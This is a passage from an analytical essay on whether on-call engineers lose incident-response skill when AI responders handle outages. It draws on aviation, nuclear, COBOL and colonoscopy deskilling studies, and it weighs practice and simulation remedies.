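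None of this research measured what happened when an exchange broke down. Technicians had to repair it, and operators probably couldn't have helped much, because a city that had switched to automatic exchanges would no longer have had enough switchboards or trained people to connect calls by hand.

Automation took over the operation of lifts and telephones but left repairs to people, who stayed in practice. An AI responder takes over repairs as well. A comparable lift would diagnose and fix its own faults until the mechanics had forgotten how, and the history of lifts provides no evidence about that situation.

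### The third seat in the cockpit

Many airliners used to carry a flight engineer, who looked after the engines, fuel and electrical systems while two pilots flew. In August 1980, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, approved a new jet, the DC-9-80, for a crew of two. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a union, objected strongly, and in March 1981 President Reagan gave a task force 120 days to review the decision.

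An on-call team today would recognize many of the arguments. Supporters of a third crew member said that automated systems were less reliable than manufacturers claimed and often added to the crew's workload. They also said a third person could help when the work suddenly became too much for two, or when a pilot fell ill. Supporters of two-person crews replied that the automation had proved reliable, and that a third person with little to do would get bored and distract the others. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) noticed in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* that pilots tended to trust whichever arrangement they were used to.

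The task force gathered data on 230 accidents involving US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980.

| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

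The only statistically significant difference is in the first row, where two-person crews look much safer, but injuries from turbulence on Boeing 747s account for most of that difference. For crew-related accidents, two-person crews did slightly better per departure but worse per hour. Judging from the figures, their flights lasted about 0.9 hours on average, compared with 1.8 for three-person crews, so they spent a larger share of their flying time taking off and landing, when most crew-related accidents happen.

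Other evidence was no clearer. When three-person crews noticed a near-collision in time to avoid it, the third crew member saw the other aircraft first in 37% of cases, about what one would expect if all three were looking equally hard. The task force also read the official files on the 74 crew-related accidents to learn whether another person would have helped. The files described what had happened but not why, and none included any analysis of crew size.

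McLucas and colleagues concluded that two-person and three-person crews had "statistically indistinguishable safety records" and that safety did not justify a third person. They could rely on more than 14 years of data covering over 19 million departures by two-person jets, and no AI responder has a comparable record.

Manufacturers had designed the jets in question for a crew of two, so the task force was not proposing to remove an engineer from an aircraft that needed one. It thought the coming Boeing 757 and 767 might be even safer because they had more backup systems and gave the crew better information. Mechanics on the ground still knew how to repair the systems, and two trained pilots remained on board.

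Airlines and unions were slow to accept two-person crews. United took delivery of its first Boeing 737 in 1968 but flew the type with three-person crews until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. ALPA, the pilots' union, maintains in *Aviation's Safeguard* that it dropped its opposition only after rigorous tests had proved two-person crews safe.

The risk of dying on a commercial flight is now less than a tenth of what it was in the 1970s. Better engines, navigation, collision warnings and training all contributed, so the trend doesn't show that two-person crews are safer than three-person crews. But it does make it hard to argue that losing the flight engineer did serious harm.

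### Air France 447

People often cite an accident that happened during this same long improvement as evidence for the fallback argument. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed with 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the flight's last minutes.

The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02 a.m., and two copilots remained. At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the airspeed probes and the computers were receiving conflicting speeds. The automatic control of engine power also disconnected, and the aircraft lost the protections that normally stop a pilot from flying dangerously slowly.

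The less experienced copilot took the controls. The aircraft was rolling to the right, and the copilot corrected this with large side-to-side movements while pulling the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The BEA later simulated this part of the flight and found that if the copilot had done nothing, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its height would hardly have changed.

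Instead the aircraft climbed and lost speed. The other copilot noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent. The first copilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. At 2:10:51, a continuous alarm began warning of a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. A pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but the first copilot applied full power and kept pulling up. Neither pilot mentioned the alarm, although it sounded for 54 seconds. Within about a minute of the autopilot disconnecting, all three speed displays were working again.

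The captain returned roughly half a minute later. The aircraft was now falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still raised, and the alarm had just stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the readings they used to detect a stall. When the copilot later lowered the nose, these readings became valid and the alarm started again, so the correct action seemed to cause the problem. The copilot reacted at least twice by pulling up. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

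This took four minutes and 23 seconds from when the autopilot disconnected. An on-call engineer at Google typically has five minutes just to respond to an alert.

Lack of practice was part of the cause. The copilot at the controls had flown 61 hours in the previous 30 days but had landed only once. Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude. They had practised handling unreliable speed readings in a simulator, but they knew the exercise was coming, and the BEA thought this had not prepared them for the surprise.

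The BEA also concluded that the crew probably never understood that they had simply lost their speed readings. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed but displayed no message about it. The displays instead showed a changing list of consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, which one copilot read out while the other flew. A clear message might have helped even a crew that was out of practice. When AI Operator calls a human, it hands over its whole investigation. This is better than what these pilots got, but reading it would take most of those four minutes.

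Better equipment might have prevented the accident. Airbus and Air France already knew about the icing and had decided to replace the probes with a newer model. Air France had modified its first aircraft two days before the accident.

### What thirteen successful crews concealed

The BEA studied 13 earlier cases of the same failure, in which Airbus A330s and similar A340s lost reliable speed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected every time, and every crew kept control. Apart from some deliberate descents, they stayed within about 1,000 feet of their original altitude.

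Yet none of the 13 crews showed any sign of having followed the official procedure for unreliable speeds, and four had not recognized the problem. The crews had managed without it, but because nothing bad had happened, the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators believed that the procedure was keeping the risk under control. A company could make the same mistake about its on-call engineers if they resolved every incident the AI passed to them and nobody checked how.

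Thirteen successes are also too few to rule out a failure rate of 20%, by the calculation used earlier for AI responders. But they show that pilots of highly automated aircraft usually did have enough skill to take over, so Air France 447 was not typical of what happens when an autopilot disconnects.

Pilots' unions make a broader claim about how often pilots prevent accidents. A white paper from Cleared to Dream estimates that 99.9994% of pilots' interventions in malfunctions do not end in an accident, and counts 50 million such successes. This would mean about 300 accidents. But many of those malfunctions might have been harmless even if nobody had intervened, and a union benefits from a high estimate. The paper is right, though, that successful rescues often go unreported, which makes it hard to estimate the value of human skill in any of these jobs.

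### Flying with one pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone for two to two and a half hours at a time during the cruise while the other sleeps. Rutten, Zon and Roelen assessed the idea for the European regulator, EASA, using interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments (*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, 2025).

When a problem cut the rest short, crews said they found it hard to work as a team again. The second pilot had just woken up and had missed everything since falling asleep. Earlier research suggests grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. The experiment found no effect of grogginess on how well crews flew, but it had few participants. On Air France 447, the captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the trouble began, by which time, the BEA thought, it was doubtless already too late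 to recover the aircraft.

EASA concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody can sufficiently demonstrate that having one pilot at the controls is as safe as having two. Its concerns were fatigue, grogginess, a solo pilot falling ill unnoticed, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and physical needs such as going to the toilet. It did not list fading skill, so its conclusion is evidence for keeping a second person available rather than for keeping people in practice. A company with one on-call engineer and one AI responder lacks that second person, however well trained the engineer is.

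EASA has not ruled out reduced-crew operations. It wants manufacturers to develop cockpits that reduce the pilots' workload and monitor their alertness, then prove the benefit in ordinary flights with two pilots. Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, reports that the regulator had planned to decide in 2027. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, doubts that anyone could ever reduce the new risks to a tolerable level.

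Rutten and colleagues could not judge how well the manufacturers' new systems would support a solo pilot because the manufacturers had not provided the details. Companies that buy an AI responder often lack similar details about it, but they can deploy it without asking a regulator.

### Reactors that need less human action

Nuclear power plants are highly automated and still have operators, partly because a reactor isn't safe as soon as it shuts down. Automatic systems can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first with about 6% of the reactor's full power. The fuel needs cooling for days or longer.

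People who step in when a system fails can help or make the failure worse. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The automation responded correctly by starting emergency pumps, but misleading instruments convinced the operators that the reactor had too much water, so they cut the flow, and part of the core melted. An engineer could likewise make an incident worse by rejecting an AI responder's correct diagnosis.

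The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally required a minimum number of individually licensed operators in each control room. Its Part 53 rules for newer reactors, as proposed in 2024, would make the requirement depend more on the design. If a plant could stay safe without any human action, its operators could work under a general licence instead of each passing the commission's examination. Such designs remove heat without pumps by relying on physical effects like the natural circulation of a coolant.

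This is a better reason than a good operating record for requiring less human skill, because engineers can test and calculate whether natural circulation will cool the fuel, whatever caused the shutdown. Nobody can do the same for an AI responder that must diagnose the fault first. A software team can sometimes get a similar guarantee by designing the service to fall back automatically to something simple. For example, a news site could show stored copies of its pages when its database fails, giving engineers hours to find the cause.

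### Whether the market supplies rare experts

The equilibrium argument assumes that if companies let most engineers lose the skill, the market will supply the few experts they still need. System administration and COBOL programming are good tests of this assumption, because in both cases most organizations stopped keeping the experts they had once needed.

Before cloud computing, a company with a busy website usually employed system administrators to install servers, replace failed disks and look after the network. Companies that rent machines from AWS, Microsoft or Google leave most of that work to the provider. Their staff still configure what they rent and handle any configuration mistakes, but many have never seen the inside of a data centre.

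The deeper knowledge moved to the providers, and the market has supplied it quite well. A disk failure that might happen once a year at a small company happens all the time at a large provider, so the provider's specialists stay in practice. The provider also owns the machines and loses customers if they fail, so it has good reason to pay those specialists. This is probably the best precedent for the claim that most people can safely forget a skill while a few keep it.

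Customers who rely on a cloud provider's experts can do little when the provider fails, as in the AWS outage of October 2025. A vendor of AI responders could also employ experts, but those experts would face a different system at every customer.

COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that many banks and government agencies still use, is a less encouraging example. When the pandemic closed businesses in March 2020, new weekly claims for unemployment benefits in the US rose from a little over 200,000 to more than six million. Several states processed claims with decades-old COBOL programs. In April, New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, publicly asked for volunteers who knew the language.

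IBM and the Open Mainframe Project, an industry group, quickly set up free training and a forum where programmers could offer their services. But a volunteer who knows COBOL still has to learn what one state's programs do and which rules they follow, while people without an income wait for their money. A shared team of incident experts would face the same problem over hours instead of weeks.

The delays had other causes besides the shortage of COBOL programmers. A thirtyfold rise in claims would have strained almost any system, and some of the failures were reportedly in newer websites connected to the old programs. A surge of requests similarly overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff.

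These cases suggest that markets supply experts much more reliably for steady work than for emergencies. A bank that changes its COBOL programs every month employs people who know them and are available when something breaks. A state that rarely changes its programs saves on those salaries for years, then needs COBOL programmers in the same week as other states. Higher pay can attract a programmer from another employer that week, but that programmer won't already know the system.

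COBOL also had a reserve of many people who had once written it for a living, some of whom were willing to come out of retirement. Nobody had paid to maintain that reserve. Companies that adopt AI responders now have a similar one, because most of their senior engineers learned incident response by hand, but much of it will be gone in twenty years. AI models can now read COBOL, which makes the shortage of COBOL programmers less serious, but an AI responder that is down can't repair itself.

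### Comparing the seven cases

| Case | Are there still operators? | Who kept the deeper knowledge? | Is there a safe state? | Time to respond | Safety or service afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts | Hardly any | Mechanics | Yes, the lift stops | Usually an hour or more | Little harm from the lost skill |
| Telephone exchanges | Very few | Technicians | Usually, though callers lose service | Minutes to hours | Employment studies don't measure it |
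| Flight engineers | Hardly any | Designers, mechanics and, in part, pilots | Not until the aircraft lands | Seconds to minutes | No measurable loss |
| Airline pilots | Yes | Pilots, designers and mechanics | Not until the aircraft lands | Seconds to minutes | Much safer overall, with rare failures to take over |
| Reactor operators | Yes | Operators and plant engineers | Only if something cools the fuel | Minutes to days | Depends heavily on the design |
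| System administration | Yes, with less hardware work | Cloud providers | Depends on the service | Minutes to hours | Routine failures are easier, but some outages hit many companies at once |
| COBOL programming | Yes, but scarce | Specialists and retired programmers | Depends on the program | Days to weeks for benefit claims | Long delays in 2020, only partly for lack of programmers |

Where operators disappeared, either the failure could wait for a repairer or other trained people were still there to deal with it. The flight engineer is the hardest case for the fallback argument, because an aircraft in the air has no safe state and the crew has little time to respond. But two pilots remained in the cockpit after the flight engineer was gone. None of the seven cases met all three of these conditions: the system had no safe state, people had only minutes to respond, and nobody available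 had kept the deeper knowledge.

The vanished occupations are also a biased sample. Lift operators may have disappeared while pilots remain because lifts are easier to make safe than aircraft. Someone who looked only at lifts and telephones would conclude that people can safely forget almost any skill. Nash's collection of incident reports has the opposite bias. The seven cases are better evidence of what makes it safe to lose a skill than of how often losing one is safe.

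Incidents vary too much for incident response to match any one of these cases. If a new release breaks a page and the team can undo it, the service has a safe state, much like a lift. If a fault is corrupting customers' records, it does more damage every minute, and engineers may have to stop the whole service to gain time. Stopping a shop's systems costs money, but stopping those of a hospital or an emergency call centre may endanger people. A team could therefore let its skill at undoing bad releases fade with much less risk than its skill at handling data corruption.

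The comparison with aviation is limited because software changes much faster than aircraft do. An Airbus A330 behaves much as it did ten years ago, so a pilot's experience stays useful, and investigators could learn from 13 earlier failures of the same equipment. A software service may change several times a day, so experience with it goes out of date sooner.

In these cases, the people who kept the deeper knowledge also kept using it. A company whose AI responder does the repairs has to arrange that practice deliberately or depend on someone else who has it. Airlines need a regulator's approval to leave one pilot alone at the controls, but a company needs no approval to let its engineers fall out of practice. It could therefore reach the combination missing from the table without deciding to.

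## How fast skill fades and whether practice can preserve it

How soon a company gets into that position depends on how quickly its engineers lose the skill. No published study seems to have tested on-call engineers before and after their company adopted an AI responder. The best evidence comes from doctors, pilots and people learning to program. It covers both experts who may be getting worse (deskilling) and beginners who may never become good (never-skilling).

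### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a US survey reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The most direct test of whether they are right comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark anything suspicious on the video. The usual measure of skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

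*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. All 19 doctors were veterans, with an average of almost 28 years' experience.

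Lack of practice can hardly explain this, because the software was on or off depending on the date and the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and concentrated less when it was off. An engineer who expects an AI responder to catch the problem could get worse in the same way, long before forgetting anything.

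AI may also not be the cause. Poland suspended its national screening programme partway through the second period, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients may have differed in ways the researchers' adjustments missed. Even with AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had before without it. Either the patients had changed, or the doctors' own searching had worsened by more than the software could make up for. The number of advanced adenomas per examination, which matter more for cancer, did not change.

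Two other studies found no loss of skill.

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 13 | 53 |
| Examinations without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 | 2,356 |
| When the doctors worked without AI | Before AI arrived, then on AI-free days | Before AI arrived, then after its removal | In rooms without AI, over three years |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | 29.7% before, 30.0% after | No decline |

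*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed the same doctors in Norway before, during and after their use of AI. It measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. However, these doctors did no better with AI, so they may not have relied on it. The margin of error also allows for a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

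Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline was temporary, because those doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) studied a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the other rooms did not fall over three years, which makes this explanation less convincing. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, and this could have hidden a loss.

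*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Together, the results suggest that experts who keep doing part of the work unaided probably lose little skill, though their attention may slip. They are much weaker evidence about an engineer who hasn't traced a fault for two years, because these doctors were still moving the camera and looking at the screen even with AI switched on.

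### Which skills pilots lose first

Pilots are more like that engineer, because the autopilot does most of the flying. Gan and Gan cite simulator evidence from Casner and colleagues (2014) that airline pilots who rely on automation keep their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. They also cite Arthur and colleagues (1998), who found that unused skills faded faster if they were mental or demanded accuracy than if they were physical.

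This is a problem for incident response, which is nearly all thinking. The ability to form a good guess about a strange failure may fade first, and it is what the company needs most when the AI can't resolve an incident. No one knows how fast it fades. Retention also depends on how well people learned the skill and how complex it is, so a figure from one profession would not apply exactly to another.

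Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. According to Gan and Gan, recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. Pilots who are good at flying by hand may choose to do it more often, so practice may not explain the whole difference. Still, if engineers are anything like pilots, senior staff who learned incident response before AI are a less reliable backup than they seem, because ten years of handling outages may help less than having handled a few recently.

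### Learning to program with AI

The evidence is better for people who are still learning, because researchers can randomly assign who gets the AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 software engineers, most of them junior. All of them knew Python but not Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that would write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

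The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the part of the quiz most like incident response. People without AI had run into more errors during the task, and Anthropic, which published the study, thinks they learned to debug by resolving them.

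The researchers also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant.

| What people did with the AI | People | Average score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Requested code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
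| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to find errors and check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, as good as the group without AI, while the twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33%. So the whole loss occurred among people who let the AI do the thinking. The people who scored lowest and worked slowest gave the AI their errors to solve, which is roughly what an on-call engineer does with an AI responder.

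These groups are tiny, though, and people chose their own approach, so stronger programmers may simply have asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the task, so it measured what people had taken in, not what they would remember in a month.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found that students who used AI earned much better grades on a coding assignment, 89% against 69%, but remembered less about their work immediately afterwards. Two days later, 41% of them could not recall a single line of the code, compared with 4% of students who had worked without AI. This suggests that many of them had barely read what they handed in, though it doesn't show that they would be unable to find a fault in it.

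AI can also improve learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) collects experiments in which AI helped learning and others in which it hurt. In one, about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics. Those with an AI tutor did 48% better in practice than students without one, then 17% worse on an exam where nobody had AI. A version of the tutor that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice scores even more and did no detectable harm on the exam. In another experiment, with 211 people, access to an AI raised scores on a later test taken without it, mostly among those who had asked it to explain concepts.

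Fan considers it plausible but unproven that the outcome depends on who does the mental work. Researchers have randomly assigned people different tools, but they can't assign how people think.

There is also less independent evidence than the number of papers suggests. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) identifies a shift in how newer cohorts practise, but its field data cannot establish that AI caused the shift. It relies on Shen and Tamkin's experiment for evidence of cause and effect, so a lot of the evidence depends on those 52 engineers.

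### Engineers who never learn

Beginners can't learn on the job unless someone hires them. Fan cites Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), which both report declines in junior hiring at firms that adopt AI. This evidence is early and isn't specific to on-call work. Firms that adopt AI may also differ from others in ways that affect hiring.

Hiring figures would not settle the matter, because a company can hire as many junior engineers as ever and give them no incidents to investigate. There don't seem to be any public figures on how many incidents junior engineers handle now compared with a few years ago.

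Suppose new engineers used to handle 50 incidents a year, and an AI responder now closes 90% of them. An engineer who starts now handles five a year and needs ten years to see as many as a predecessor saw in one. By then the company will probably have rewritten much of the service, so the early lessons will be out of date. The five remaining incidents are also likely to be hard, which makes them poor ones to start with.

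AI doesn't always hold beginners back. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared doctors who had learned colonoscopy with and without AI, and report that training with AI improved the quality of their later work. The study included only six doctors, so this could be luck. In Norway, Pedersen and colleagues found that less experienced doctors detected more growths while they had AI. After it was taken away, they did no better or worse than before they had it, after adjusting for differences between patients.

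A colonoscopy trainee still does the searching, and the software points out what the trainee might have missed. An AI responder usually finishes its investigation before the engineer has looked at anything, so it is closer to the tutor that gave solutions than to the one that gave hints.

Beginners can also learn the wrong thing. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) use the term "mis-skilling" for a flawed ability that is mistaken for a real one. For example, a new engineer who learned from Claude's reading of Palcuie's graph would have learned to add machines whenever the cache failed, and might feel competent until the next outage exposed the mistake.

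Asking engineers whether they feel ready is not much use. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had done with simulated patients. They also cite research in which people who relied more on AI became worse at spotting its errors without becoming less confident.

### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

Regulators of dangerous work require people to practise. Gan and Gan summarize the US rules. A reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter (56 or 60 hours) to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job. Operators also take a test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type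 of aircraft within the past 90 days.

The shifts and landings keep people familiar with normal operation but do little to prepare them for an emergency, because most are uneventful. Three landings, for example, would not have taught the Air France 447 copilots to fly by hand at high altitude. That is why the simulator sessions and tests exist as well.

Google's advice to put every engineer on call once or twice a quarter resembles the rule for reactor operators. The advice worked when engineers on call handled incidents themselves. Once an AI responder closes nearly all incidents, an engineer can be on call for a week without getting any practice, so a company that copied the nuclear rule would have to count the incidents each engineer investigates instead of the shifts they work.

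In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because using automation all the time doesn't reinforce the skill. Three years later, government auditors concluded that the agency was not well positioned to determine how often pilots did so. A software company could measure its engineers' practice much more easily, because its incident records could show who investigated each failure and whether that person had seen the AI's answer first.

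### Simulated outages

Kalache wants software companies to rehearse rare failures as airlines do. Modern jet engines shut down in flight less than once per 100,000 engine hours. A pilot who flies a twin-engined jet for 800 hours a year over 30 years accumulates 48,000 engine hours, and so will probably never have a shutdown. Yet US captains must complete recurrent training or a check every six months, about 60 times in such a career, with scenarios such as an engine failing during take-off.

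Rehearsal works well in aviation partly because training designers know what an engine failure looks like. Nobody can script the incident that next year's AI responder will fail to resolve. Rehearsal makes more sense for the ordinary failures that engineers would have to handle while the AI is down, such as a bad release or a full disk.

The best evidence that simulation improves real work comes from medicine. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review by McGaghie and colleagues in which simulation with deliberate practice, meaning repeated attempts at a defined skill with feedback, produced better results than traditional clinical training. For the fallback argument, this suggests that ordinary work isn't always the best way to learn, and that a company that loses its routine incidents might be able to replace them with better training. But the review concerned specific skills, and tracing an unfamiliar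 fault through a large system is much less well-defined. Gan and Gan caution that somebody has to check, task by task, whether exercises cover the range of cases that people used to meet at work.

Surprise is also hard to simulate, as the Air France 447 accident showed. In a scheduled drill, everyone is awake and knows what is coming.

Software companies can practice with game days, simulations, tabletop exercises and chaos engineering, according to InfoQ. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an imaginary outage. This is cheap and helps them learn to coordinate, but they don't practice tracing a fault. In chaos engineering, engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest responds. Doing this on the live system shows them how it really behaves, but may cause the kind of outage they are preparing for.

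Kalache's employer, Rootly, developed an exercise with the training company Uptime Labs that falls between these. An engineer uses monitoring tools to manage an outage at an imaginary online shop, while AI models play the other people involved and demand updates. Kalache thinks it feels real, which is encouraging, but neither Kalache nor InfoQ reports whether engineers who had done such exercises handled later outages better.

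Engineers need a broken system to practice diagnosis. Kalache used to give students broken infrastructure to repair, after Dropbox complained that graduates of the programming school Kalache had co-founded had too little troubleshooting experience. Clark and colleagues wrote software that tests AI agents by breaking a test system in any of thousands of ways, and it could presumably train people too.

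AI could also coach engineers. Fan cites a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and guided them. They improved by almost a full standard deviation, which is a large effect. An on-call team could do something similar with last week's incidents. The engineer would get the alert and the logs and write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The team would have to choose incidents whose cause people had confirmed, or engineers would sometimes learn the AI's mistakes. Beginners might need more direct help, because in another trial in Fan's collection, with 329 students, those who received only questions to reflect on often did nothing with them.

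### Working real incidents without AI

Engineers could instead keep some real incidents for themselves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that companies should rotate people through the job of supervising AI agents, protect their attention, and adopt procedures that preserve their skill. Their position paper gives reasons for these measures but does not test them.

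The colonoscopy studies come closest to testing AI-free shifts, but their results conflict. Regular AI-free days did not prevent the decline in Poland, while doctors in Japan who worked without AI in half of the rooms lost no skill. If the Polish doctors' problem was attention, more unaided work may not fix it. Hidden test cases might help more, since people tend to look harder when they know there is something to find.

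Working without AI also makes users wait longer for a fix. Suppose an AI responder fixes an ordinary incident in 10 minutes and an engineer needs an hour. If each of eight engineers handles one incident a month alone, that is 96 incidents and 80 extra hours of disruption a year. That is far too much for a service allowed only 13 minutes of downtime a quarter. A team could restrict the practice to minor incidents, but then engineers would get no practice on the services where their skill matters most.

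A better compromise may be to let the AI stop the harm and leave the diagnosis to a person. Once the AI has rolled back a release or moved traffic elsewhere, users are no longer waiting, so an engineer can spend an hour finding out what went wrong before reading the AI's explanation. This preserves the part of the work that probably teaches the most, but it takes time the engineer could spend on other work, and it depends on the engineer not reading the explanation early.

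Nobody appears to have published a test of this arrangement on engineers, but a company could run one. It would need to measure how well its engineers diagnose faults by hand before it adopts an AI responder, so that it has a baseline for later comparison.
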